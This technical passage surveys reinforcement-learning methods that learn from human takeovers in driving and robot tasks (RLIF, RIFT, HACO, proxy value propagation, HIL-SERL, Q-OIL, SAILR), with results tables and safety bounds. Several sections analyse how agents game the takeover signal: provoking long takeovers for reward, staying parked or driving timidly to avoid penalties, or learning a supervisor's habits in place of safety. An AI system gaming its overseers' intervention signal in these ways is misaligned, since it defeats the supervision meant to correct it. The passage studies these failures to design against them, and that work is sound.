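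With no task reward, the agent gains nothing from the supervisor's good driving, so it no longer has that reason to steer at the barrier. It could still get a higher return by causing one long takeover instead of several short ones, because the steps under human control carry no penalty.

The method needs takeovers to be more likely after bad actions. Its model of the supervisor separates skill at driving from skill at judging, much as a passenger who drives badly may still notice that the car is drifting. The human drives with policy $\pi_H$ but judges actions with a value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$, which belongs to a possibly better policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The human takes over with probability $\beta$, for example 0.95, whenever

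$$Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi_H(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s, \pi(s)) + \delta,$$

and with probability $1-\beta$ otherwise. A small tolerance $\delta$ describes a supervisor who steps in at slight mistakes.

Under a version of this model, the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{*} - V^{\tilde\pi} \le \min\left\{V^{*} - V^{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\ V^{*} - V^{\pi_H}\right\} + \frac{\delta m}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable return and $m$ is the share of time in which the learned policy acts differently from $\pi_H$ or $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whichever is larger. Two real-valued commands almost never match exactly, so in continuous control $m$ is close to 1. Suppose the best return is 90, the human's driving earns 50, and the policy behind their judgement would earn 85. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee puts the agent within $5 + 10 = 15$ points of the best return. The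 corresponding bound for DAgger, which relies on the human's driving, is $40 + 10 = 50$. The proof assumes that the agent finds a policy that best avoids takeovers, and that the supervisor compares actions correctly in every state.

Experiments with programmed supervisors confirm that judgement matters. The table shows results with the weakest supervisor in each task. Scores for the pen task are success rates, and an expert scores 100 on the other two tasks.

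| Simulated task | Supervisor's own score | *RLIF*, takeovers after bad actions | *RLIF*, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

These supervisors chose poor actions but still had good value functions for judging the agent. When the experimenters also gave the walker's supervisor a worse value function, the agent's score fell from 103 to 67, and it fell to 34 with the worst value function. An agent can therefore outperform a supervisor who is unskilled at the controls, as long as that supervisor can recognise mistakes.

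A person also supervised a real robot arm on two further tasks, each starting from five imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds of training, or 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

### Whether people take over after bad actions

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the assumption about timing in 24 training runs, in which eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. They used a separately trained value function to compare the robot's actions with the best available ones. Relative to the best, the robot's actions were about equally good whether or not the person took over. People took over after periods when the robot had made little progress or had moved further from its goal.

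A rule based on recent progress also predicted takeovers better than a rule based on the latest action, but neither was accurate. When the progress rule predicted a takeover, the person took over 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent for the action rule and 8.4 per cent for random guesses. The study's procedure had people step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress, which may explain part of the pattern. Someone supervising a car near a cliff might react much more to single actions.

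If takeovers follow a long stall, penalising the last action before the takeover mostly penalises the wrong behaviour. In a further test with four people and two simulated tasks, *RLIF* failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. It succeeded on the real arm, where an expert user supervised different tasks, so the results don't conflict, but they do suggest that the method is sensitive to who is supervising. The four people's corrections were also often poor, which supports the decision not to treat them as ideal demonstrations.

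### Many ways to avoid a takeover

Even a supervisor with perfect timing may leave the agent's task unclear. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe each policy by its occupancy $d(s,a)$, the share of discounted time that it spends in each combination of state and action. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the probability of a takeover there, the policy's takeover rate is

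$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The achievable occupancies form a polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon. The takeover rate is linear in $d$, so the occupancies of the policies with the lowest rate form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner or much larger.

Suppose a delivery car can only deliver parcels, stay parked, speed, or mix the three, and that delivering is worth 10 points and parking nothing. If a supervisor takes over only when the car speeds, any mix of delivering and staying parked avoids takeovers, and these policies differ by up to 10 points. If the supervisor also takes over when the car stays parked, only a policy of always delivering avoids takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues call takeovers informative when the policies that avoid them differ little in true reward. The supervisor described in the guarantee for *RLIF* is informative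 because they respond to shortfalls in every state.

With a less informative supervisor, *RLIF* has nothing with which to choose between delivering and parking. Its algorithm also rewards randomness in the policy, so in the limit it picks the most random behaviour that avoids takeovers. Pronovost and colleagues propose using an earlier policy $\pi_0$ to make the choice, for example one trained on demonstrations. Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning or RIFT, maximises

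$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr)\right],$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy departs from $\pi_0$ and $\omega$ is a small weight. The agent thus changes its behaviour to avoid takeovers but otherwise stays close to what it did before. The optimal policy for this objective provably has a lower takeover rate than $\pi_0$, unless $\pi_0$ already had the lowest possible rate. This is a guarantee about takeovers, and success at the task still depends on what $\pi_0$ has learned.

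In a simulated moon landing, a programmed supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. Both methods learned to avoid these stops, but *RLIF* did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT landed. In another version of the task, *RLIF*'s success rate fell from 62 per cent when the supervisor acted at once to 1 per cent when it acted 32 steps late, while RIFT's stayed at 99 per cent or above.

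RIFT also still succeeded in 95 per cent of tests when the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps that called for a stop. Random needless stops did more damage. Success fell to 61 per cent when they would have interrupted 99 per cent of normal landings, because the agent rarely saw how an attempt ended. The comparison would be different on a real machine, where a missed stop can mean a crash.

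No rule for choosing among takeover-free policies works for every task. If at least two such policies have different occupancies, then whichever one the rule picks, some reward function makes another better. Pronovost and colleagues illustrated this by giving RIFT a prior policy trained only to avoid takeovers. The prior policy landed successfully nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed that rate. All their supervisors were programs, and training took 2.5 million steps, far more than a person could watch.

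They also found that the way a program records a takeover can introduce an unnoticed penalty. If the program treats a takeover as the true end of an episode, the agent loses all later reward. With one point per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, that loss is worth up to 100 points. In their test, this alone made the agent avoid stops above all else, although the explicit penalty was zero, and its success rate fell sharply. The alternative is to stop the episode but still include the estimated value of the next state in the critic's target. Kendall's learning car, whose score was the distance covered before a takeover, relied on the loss of later reward. If the agent instead loses a point at each step, for example to encourage speed, it can reduce its total loss by ending the episode early, which again gives it a reason to provoke takeovers.

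### Timid agents and supervisors' habits

On the winding road, a third option is to stay parked, which earns nothing and never causes a takeover. For the agent that needs help on one trip in five, parking is better than driving if the penalty is above 30. For a beginner that needs help on nine trips in ten, parking is better once the penalty exceeds about 10.6, and an agent that stays parked gets no experience to learn from. A penalty of 20 would therefore suit the more skilled agent but stop the beginner from learning. *Res-HIL* reduces this risk by setting the penalty in proportion to the task reward and capping the total penalty in episodes with many takeovers.

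An agent can achieve a low safety cost by driving timidly. Peng and colleagues trained one agent only to copy the teacher, and its safety cost was 0.13 per trip, compared with 0.56 for their own method. But it averaged 15 km/h instead of 27.5 and reached its destination on 57 per cent of trips instead of 85. Its caution came from imitation rather than a takeover penalty, but it would have ranked first on safety cost alone. Driving at 15 km/h on a motorway would also endanger other people.

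An agent can also learn its supervisor's habits instead of learning to be safe. In one of the moon-landing tests by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor watched only the craft's horizontal motion. RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which this supervisor never penalised. In another test, an overcautious supervisor stopped descents that even an expert would have made. As a result, RIFT learned to come down very slowly and sometimes circled back for a second attempt, though it still completed the task.

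If people take over when progress stalls, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, an agent that learns to avoid takeovers may learn to keep moving when it should wait. For example, a car that edges forward at a blind junction might cause fewer takeovers from an impatient supervisor than one that stops to look. Developers can check for this in a simulator by removing the supervisor and counting collisions and completed trips separately, since the takeover rate would improve whether the agent had become safer or had only learned to keep moving.

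## Learning from the actions the human supplies

A penalty for takeovers gives the agent a reason to avoid them but no example of what it should have done instead, which the supervisor's commands can supply. If the program keeps recording what the agent proposes while the supervisor drives, every step of a takeover yields two actions for the same state: the agent's rejected action $a$ and the human's action $a_H$. In the earlier example of the parked lorry, the agent proposed steering 5° to the right and the driver steered 6° to the left. The pair is evidence that the driver prefers 6° left to 5° right at this spot, but it doesn't show how strong the preference is or what the driver thinks of 3° left or gentle braking.

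### Copying an action or raising its value

Imitation trains the policy to choose the human's action $a_H$ in similar states and discards the agent's action $a$. If the policy draws its commands from a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this training moves the mean $\mu(s)$ to reduce $(\mu(s) - a_H)^2$. The agent can then hardly drive better than the person it copies. If that person passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the mean command steers toward the obstacle.

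The alternative is to train the critic so that its estimate rises for the human's action $a_H$ and falls for the agent's action $a$. The actor then moves towards actions with higher estimates, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This method uses both actions, and the Bellman equation propagates the changed estimates to earlier states, so a takeover can also affect how the agent approaches the lorry.

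However, the human has judged only two steering angles, and the critic has to estimate the values of all the others. If its estimates rise from 5° right to 6° left, they may keep rising to 12° left, an angle that could put the car in the path of oncoming traffic. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a method for robot arms, shapes the critic's estimates over a neighbourhood of the human's action.

### Human-AI Copilot Optimization

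Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained a driving agent from such pairs without any reward from the environment. Their method, HACO, learns a proxy value function $Q$, which takes the place of the usual estimate of future reward. For each record, training reduces

$$\bigl(Q(s,a_{\text{exec}}) - y\bigr)^2 + I\,\bigl(Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_H)\bigr),$$

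where $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second term pushes the value of the rejected action down and the value of the human's action up. The first is a Bellman update without a reward, with the target

$$y = \gamma\bigl(Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\bigr).$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ over the policy's choices is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied those choices are. The entropy term therefore encourages the agent to try different actions wherever the supervisor lets it. Without enough variety, the agent would rarely reach states with high proxy values, and those values would spread only slowly to the states before them.

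The proxy value describes how human and agent drive together, so an agent that maximised it alone could gain by provoking takeovers. Li and colleagues therefore charge a cost based on the angle between the two actions, treating each action as an arrow with steering and acceleration as its coordinates:

$$C = 1 - \frac{a \cdot a_H}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert a_H \rVert}.$$

The cost is 0 if the agent's and driver's action vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, for example if the agent chooses full acceleration and the driver brakes. HACO applies this cost only on the first step of a takeover. A second critic estimates the total cost that will follow an action, and the actor maximises the proxy value plus the entropy minus this expected cost.

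Basing the penalty on the angle between the agent's action and the supervisor's is meant to protect an agent that has already corrected its mistake when a slow supervisor takes over. If both are braking by then, the agent receives no penalty. But the angle doesn't measure how hard each one brakes, so an agent that brakes with a tenth of the supervisor's force also receives no penalty, even if it would have hit the wall.

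### What 50 minutes of supervision achieved

In the main experiment, a person with a steering wheel and pedals supervised a simulated car among traffic and obstacles. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of them. Li and colleagues then tested the agent without a supervisor in 50 new scenes. Over three training runs, it reached its destination on 83 per cent of trips, with an average safety cost of 0.79, where each collision adds 1. A human driver reached the destination on 98 per cent of trips, with an average safety cost of 0.16.

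The total safety cost during training was about 30. Soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, achieved a similar success rate of 82 per cent without a supervisor, but it needed a million steps and accumulated a safety cost of about 2,768. HG-DAgger, which only copies the human's actions, reached a success rate of 4 per cent. Intervention weighted regression, which also copies them but gives takeovers extra weight, reached 64 per cent. The figures for HG-DAgger and intervention weighted regression each come from a single run.

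Li and colleagues also changed parts of the method, mostly with one run per version:

| Version | Success in tests | Safety cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Rare but long takeovers | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Fixed cost of 1 per takeover | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| No takeover cost | 0.00 | 1.07 |

Without the cost, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road, like the agent that Peng, Li and colleagues trained without a limit on takeovers. With a fixed cost, it never left its starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this to badly timed takeovers, which penalised correct actions so often that the agent could not learn to drive.

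HACO performed worse in a later study. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) ran it in the same simulator with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel. It reached its destination on only 14 per cent of test trips, although the human drove for 19,200 of 40,000 steps. A keyboard gives coarser commands than a wheel, so the human's actions may have been worse.

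### Proxy value propagation

HACO's preference term has no natural limit, because the critic can always reduce it further by moving the two values apart. Peng, Mo and colleagues replace it with fixed labels of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the rejected one:

$$\bigl(Q(s,a_H) - 1\bigr)^2 + \bigl(Q(s,a) + 1\bigr)^2.$$

A Bellman update without reward then spreads these labels to the rest of the agent's experience, so the method is called proxy value propagation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action has a target of 0.99 if it leads to a state where an approved action is available. Fifty steps before the approved action, the value is about 0.61.

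Labeling an action's value doesn't require knowing the next state, so the method can lower the value of the agent's rejected action without carrying it out. Rewards of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the agent's would not work the same way, because a Bellman update requires the state that followed the action, and that state is unknown for a rejected action. The program could therefore apply only the +1. In a preliminary experiment, this taught the agent to misbehave all the time so that the human would keep control.

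The labels don't completely remove the incentive. The last action before a takeover led to a state in which the human's action has a value of 1, so the Bellman update gives that last action a value of 0.99. The agent learns not to repeat the rejected command, but a reckless approach followed by a human-style rescue can still get as high a value as careful driving.

Two changes made the supervisor's work easier. The agent does not add random noise to its actions, because people found it tiring to monitor and correct a jittering car. Each training batch also contains equal numbers of steps from takeovers and from the agent's own driving. Without this balance, some agents forgot how to pull away at the start of a trip because it takes only a few steps, even though the human had shown them several times.

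With the keyboard, the trained agent reached its destination on 86 per cent of test trips after 40,000 steps, of which the human drove 14,600. Without the Bellman update, success fell to 22 per cent, which supports training a critic instead of only copying the human's actions. In a second simulator, success fell from 73 to 20 per cent when the agent sampled its actions from a distribution, and to 33 per cent without balanced batches. Human time limited the number of runs. Each result is for the best version of the agent saved during training, so the figures somewhat overstate the agent's performance.

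### Trials on real mobile robots

The method dates from 2023, and its first tests all took place in simulators. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted it for a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot. They kept the labels and the Bellman update but also trained the policy directly to imitate the human's actions. The robots made five decisions a second and started with no demonstrations, reward or pretrained policy. Each training session lasted 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time.

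In one task, a robot had to travel along a corridor 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images, while people walked about and sometimes stepped in front of it. The table compares the results with those of a policy trained only to copy about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each test had 20 trials.

| Corridor test | Copying | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight ahead | 25% | 100% |
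| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stopping for a person who appears suddenly | 60% | 100% |

The copying policy often got stuck facing a wall, and it also made unnecessary emergency stops. Peng, Liu and Zhou suspect that it had learned to respond to irrelevant details of the image, such as the lighting.

In the other task, the robots had to follow a person from about four metres away. The four-legged robot succeeded in every trial, including 20 in which the person set off at a right angle to it, which nobody had done during training. The copying policy failed all 20 because the robot lost sight of the person and could not recover. The delivery robot did slightly less well, with 80 per cent success on left-hand curves and 85 per cent when the person stopped suddenly.

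These are good results for so little training. But the real-robot trials included no other method that learns from takeovers, so they don't separate the effect of the value labels from the effect of collecting data when the robot was about to fail. An 85 or 90 per cent success rate at avoiding obstacles is also too low for a robot to work unsupervised among people.

### Letting the outcome judge the correction

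Learning from proxy values assumes that the human's preference is correct. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead treat a correction as experience whose worth depends on what happens next. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses a program that detects from camera images when a robot arm has completed its task and then gives a reward of 1. An ordinary off-policy algorithm learns from that reward, whether the commands came from the agent or the human.

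The human's influence comes from how the system stores and samples the data. A demonstration buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a second buffer collects everything that happens during training. The system puts corrections in both buffers but the agent's own steps only in the second, and it draws half of each training batch from each buffer. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 20,000, a step from a correction appears in training nearly eight times as often as one of the agent's own steps. The agent therefore trains often on the human's solutions, but it can still learn a faster one.

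Luo and colleagues trained the system on real robot arms. The comparison policies copied the same number of human demonstrations or corrections. Four of the tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Training time | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, copying | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
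| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Copying the human could hardly have produced the gain in speed, which arises because the critic assigns higher value to actions that reach the reward sooner. Safety depended on both the human and a fast low-level controller that limited the arm's commands during contact. In one task, knocking a block out of a tower with a whip, the movement was too fast for the human to correct, so the system learned from demonstrations and its own attempts.

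Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly letting the robot struggle and then finishing the task for it. If long takeovers keep ending in success, the critic overestimates the value of the states where the takeovers began, especially early in training, and learning can become unstable. They found that the robot improved faster when the human made specific corrections and let it explore in between. Li and colleagues similarly found that short, frequent takeovers worked much better than rare, long ones in driving.

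### A successor for assembly work

When a robot fits a window into a wall, the window can jam, and correcting this may take several coordinated movements. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to install a panel half a metre square with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. The agent chooses a sequence of ten commands at a time rather than a single command, and each sequence lasts one second. Its critic rates the whole sequence the arm actually carried out, including any part the human supplied.

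Tilting a jammed panel either left or right may free it, but averaging the two movements can wedge it more tightly. The agent therefore learns from a model that can represent several distinct recoveries. Unlike HIL-SERL, the system stores corrections only with the online data and not in the demonstration buffer, which holds 50 fixed demonstrations. Before learning online, it collects 10,000 steps without changing the policy, so that the critic's first updates don't rely on demonstrations alone.

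The operator supervised three hours of training for each method. In one version of the task, the panel started on a rack, and in a harder version the robot had to pick it up from a random position on the ground. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts without human help.

| Method | Success from rack | Success from ground | Human control during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% | 12 and 15 min |
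| No takeovers | 87% | 76% | none |
| No initial data collection | 90% | 89% | 40 and 28 min |
| One command at a time | 53% | 56% | 17 and 35 min |
| HIL-SERL | 92% | 82% | 20 and 26 min |

Takeovers helped most once the panel had entered the opening. In the harder version, an agent trained without takeovers seated 81 per cent of the panels it had begun to insert, while the full method seated them all. Sequences of commands also mattered, but HIL-SERL did well with single commands, so sequences are not necessary for every learning algorithm.

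Jin and colleagues report one training session for each method, with one operator providing all the demonstrations and corrections, and they did not test the methods on a real robot. The minutes of human control also leave out the time the operator spent watching, ready to intervene, during the three-hour sessions, so the figure of 12 minutes understates the operator's work.

### How good people's corrections are

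All these methods rely to some extent on the human's action being a good one. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured this in their 24 training runs with eight supervisors, which contained about 40,000 steps under human control. The simulated robot earned a reward only when it completed its task, so the value of an action under the best policy depends on how many steps remain. If $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$, then $Q^*(s,a)$ is proportional to $\gamma^{n(s,a)}$. This lets them turn a critic's estimates into a ratio,

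$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)},$$

where $a^*$ is the best action. A ratio of 1 is perfect. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16, so where the best action would put the goal 20 steps away, a typical correction would put it about 63 steps away.

Measured from start to finish, 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than an expert would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from its goal. Depending on the supervisor, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. This matters for methods that learn from pairs of human and robot actions, such as HACO and proxy value propagation, which always treat the human's action as better.

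The measure relies on estimates from a learned critic, which may undervalue movements that are rare in its training data. It also scores actions by how fast they progress towards the goal, so lifting the arm away from someone's hand would score badly, although it may be what the supervisor should do.

Some corrections were reasonable but followed a different plan from the agent's. A person might guide the gripper to an object's left side when the agent was learning to grasp it from the right. By the end of training, the agent's choices in these states were typically at least as good as the human's. Strict imitation would have pulled the agent back and forth between the two plans.

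### Why Q-OIL rewards takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that corrections are better used as suggestions of what to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, gives each step of a takeover a small bonus $b$. To keep the agent from seeking takeovers for the sake of the bonus, it trains two critics with different targets:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{task critic:}\quad & r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'),\\
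\text{optimistic critic:}\quad & r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').
\end{aligned}$$

The actor learns mainly from the optimistic critic and, to a small extent, by imitating the human. Both targets use the task critic for all later steps, so the human's action gains exactly $b$ and the action that led to the takeover gains nothing.

With a single critic, the bonuses would add up. In the experiments, $b$ was 0.025 and $\gamma$ was 0.99. If a takeover lasts 50 steps and the critic expects the human's actions to continue, the action just before it gains

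$$\gamma b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{50}}{1-\gamma} \approx 0.98.$$

Completing the task is worth 1, so provoking a long takeover would look almost as good as success. In simulation, the single-critic version did worse as the bonus grew, while the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

Methods such as *RLIF* penalise what the agent did before or at the start of a takeover, while Q-OIL's bonus rewards what the human did during it. The two signals are compatible because a swerve can be a mistake while the driver's recovery is worth learning from. HACO already uses both by penalising the start of a takeover and raising the value of the human's action. The signals conflict only if the bonus propagates back to the swerve.

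Q-OIL leaves out the penalty because people tended to take over after a long stall, when the latest action was no worse than usual. Only the task reward then discourages the agent from needing help. The task critic estimates what the agent's own policy would achieve from the next state, so a situation that only the human can resolve should eventually get a low value. Until the critic has enough data, it can still overestimate the value of such situations, as Luo and colleagues describe.

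The bonus has less influence later in training because takeovers become rarer and make up a smaller share of the stored data. It doesn't vanish for an action that only the human has taken in a given state. But close to the goal, a bonus of 0.025 is worth less than three steps of delay, so a clearly faster action still has the higher value.

*RLIF* and HIL-SERL both failed to learn in the simulated tests with four supervisors, where Q-OIL succeeded most often of the six methods. HIL-SERL did learn on real arms, where training was longer, which suggests that it needs more data when corrections are poor. With a programmed supervisor that never failed, most methods learned well, and copying the supervisor was competitive.

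The cleanest test of the bonus is a comparison with the same method at $b = 0$. Teegavarapu and colleagues ran this comparison on a real two-armed robot, where the agent learned to correct the commands that a pretrained model produced from images and instructions. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of 30 attempts with the bonus, and in none without it. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 per cent of ten attempts with the bonus, and in 30 per cent without it. The human controlled 18 per cent of the training steps with the bonus and 25 per cent without it in the bottle task, and 11 per cent and 24 per cent in the pouring task. These differences are large, but they come from few attempts and only two tasks.

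### When the human is cautious on purpose

A supervisor's action can be a poor example for the agent to imitate even when the supervisor makes no mistake. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb, the agent proposes full acceleration, and the supervisor brakes to a halt. This is good evidence that braking is safe and that the supervisor considers acceleration dangerous, but weak evidence that stopping is the best way to drive past a pedestrian. Slowing down and leaving more room might be just as safe and delay fewer people.

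Copying the supervisor treats braking as the best action. Proxy value propagation does too, because it labels braking +1 and doesn't label the resulting loss of speed. Li and colleagues found that their agents drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions, which they attribute to the supervisor usually rescuing the car by slowing it down. HACO's agent also scored lower than the one trained with soft actor-critic, 349 points against 387, although their success rates were almost the same. The score includes a reward for speed, so slower driving may account for part of the gap.

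Supervisors can partly correct this bias by also taking over when the agent is too timid. These takeovers give the agent examples in which standing still is the rejected action and moving on is the preferred one, which it doesn't get from a supervisor who intervenes only in danger. In the corridor trials, a robot passed the emergency-stop test only if it set off again after the person had left. The robot trained with takeovers passed all 20 times.

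Methods with a task reward can improve on the supervisor's actions. HIL-SERL and Q-OIL record what happens after braking, so the critic can learn that a needless stop lowers the expected return. At ten decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a five-second stop reduces the value of reaching the destination by about 40 per cent. If the agent later slows down without stopping and the supervisor allows it, the critic can learn that this is better. An overcautious supervisor who blocks the attempt prevents the critic from learning this, which is the problem that value-based triggers address.

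But the reward contains little information about the danger, because the supervisor prevented the collision and the data don't include what full acceleration would have led to. HIL-SERL doesn't use the rejected action as a warning, so its critic has to infer the danger from other experience. The penalties in *RLIF* do discourage the behaviour that led to the takeover, without endorsing the braking. With no task reward, however, they give the agent no reason to prefer slowing down to stopping.

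A method could separate what is safe from what is best by treating the rejected action only as evidence of danger and using the task reward to choose among the actions the supervisor allows. None of these experiments tests that combination cleanly. Peng, Mo and colleagues added the simulator's reward to proxy value propagation but kept the +1 label on the human's action. The safety cost fell from 0.90 to 0.77 per trip and the success rate fell from 86 to 76 per cent, but there were too few runs to tell whether either difference is real.

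Supervisors could also record why they took over. Jin and colleagues distinguish takeovers that prevent a jam from those meant to show the agent how to recover in a rare situation, but their training treats both alike. If a driver could mark a stop as a precaution, the program could lower the value of accelerating towards the pedestrian without raising the value of stopping at every kerb.

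## What can be proved about safety during and after training

In the driving experiments, supervised agents had far fewer collisions in training than unsupervised ones, but those results hold for particular simulators, roads and supervisors. A proof can also cover situations that nobody has tested, provided its assumptions hold there. Wagener and colleagues proved two bounds for a method called SAILR, one on the risk while a backup can take over and one on the risk when the agent acts alone.

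### Certainty, probability and averages

The strongest kind of guarantee rules out harm on every run. Induction over a controlled-invariant set gives such a guarantee, but it needs a model that covers everything the machine might do.

A bound on the probability of harm limits how often harm happens but still allows it on some runs. Cao and colleagues motivate blending in AutoSafe with such a bound, which allows the executed command to be unsafe with only a small probability at each step. In the example of the parked lorry, steering less than 3° to the left clips it, and the backup steers 6° to the left. If the agent draws its command from a normal distribution with mean 4° and standard deviation 2°, it would clip the lorry with probability 0.31. To reduce this to 0.01, the backup's command needs a weight of at least 0.55 in the blend. AutoSafe doesn't calculate its weight by solving for this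 minimum.

The probability of an unsafe command depends heavily on the period it covers. If each step had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an unsafe command, 78 per cent of trips with 1,500 steps would include at least one.

A bound on an average limits the expected amount of harm. An average of 0.1 collisions per trip could mean one collision on every tenth trip, or ten collisions on one trip in a hundred. Wagener and colleagues count at most one crash per run, so their average is a probability, apart from discounting. If $T$ is the step at which the machine first enters an unsafe state, their measure of risk is

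$$\bar V = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right],$$

where a run without a crash counts as 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that is certain to crash at step 500 has a risk of only 0.0066. It would satisfy the limit of 0.01 that Wagener and colleagues set for the constrained methods in their experiments, although at ten decisions a second it crashes after 50 seconds. All the risks in their theorems are discounted in this way.

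Some supervised methods have no bound on harm. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that the gradient in SafeExplorer is unbiased, but this result concerns learning and doesn't limit harm. They describe finding a certified bound that can be calculated from observable data as an open problem. On the four-legged Go1 robot, the recovery controller still intervened occasionally after 16 million steps, and they treat it as a permanent fallback.

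### A trigger that compares two risks

SAILR's trigger asks how much riskier the agent's proposed action is than the backup's. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated risk if the machine executes action $a$ and the backup policy $\pi_b$ controls it from then on. The backup takes over when

$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\pi_b(s)) > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold. The left-hand side is called the advantage of the action, although here a high advantage is bad because $\bar Q$ measures risk.

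Suppose the backup brakes to a halt, which carries a risk of 0.002 because another car might hit the stopped car. With $\delta = 0.001$, the agent may take any action that, followed by braking, carries a risk of at most 0.003.

SAILR compares the risk of the agent's action with the risk of the backup's action, rather than with an absolute limit such as 0.01. Suppose the backup brakes, and braking on ice leads to a crash with probability 0.9. If the agent proposes steering into the skid, with a risk of 0.4, SAILR leaves it in control because steering is less risky than braking. An absolute limit of 0.01 would trigger the backup. Because SAILR uses this relative comparison, the theorems require the backup to be safe from the starting states, but not everywhere.

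The theorems also require that the risk estimates are not too optimistic. For every state before a crash and every action, the estimate must satisfy

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \sigma \ge \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\bar Q(s',\pi_b(s'))\right],$$

with $\bar Q = 1$ once the machine has crashed. The number $\sigma$ measures how far the estimate for one step may fall short of the estimate for the next. Exact estimates have $\sigma = 0$. If every estimate may be wrong by up to $e$, then $\sigma$ can be as large as $(1+\gamma)e$. Simulating further ahead reduces it, but only by a factor of $\gamma$ for each step, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 69 steps to halve $\sigma$.

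### The bound while the backup can take over

For any agent, trained or untrained, Wagener and colleagues prove that the risk of the executed policy satisfies

$$\bar V_{\text{exec}} \le \bar Q_0 + \frac{\delta + \sigma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar Q_0$ is the backup's estimated risk from the start of the run.

The proof adds up small increases in risk. If the backup controlled the whole run, the estimated risk would be $\bar Q_0$. Letting the agent act for one step before the backup takes over raises the estimate by at most $\delta$, because the trigger blocks any action that would raise it more. An overridden step does not raise it. In either case, the true increase can exceed the estimated one by up to $\sigma$ because of estimation error. The same bounds apply at every later step, and their discounted sum is the fraction in the formula.

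With exact estimates, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the threshold alone adds at most 0.1 to the bound. Counting only the steps before a crash lowers this to 0.091 for a perfectly safe backup. If each estimate may be wrong by 0.001, the bound rises by another 0.199.

A designer who wants to look more than about ten seconds ahead might raise $\gamma$ to 0.999. The same threshold then gives a bound of 1, which doesn't limit a probability. To restore the bound of 0.1, the designer must lower the threshold to 0.0001 and make the estimates correspondingly more accurate.

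### Training on a problem that ends at the takeover

SAILR trains the agent on a modified version of the task, called the surrogate problem. When the backup takes over, SAILR records the agent's rejected action, gives the agent a penalty and treats the episode as finished. The backup still steers the machine to safety, but its actions don't enter the training data.

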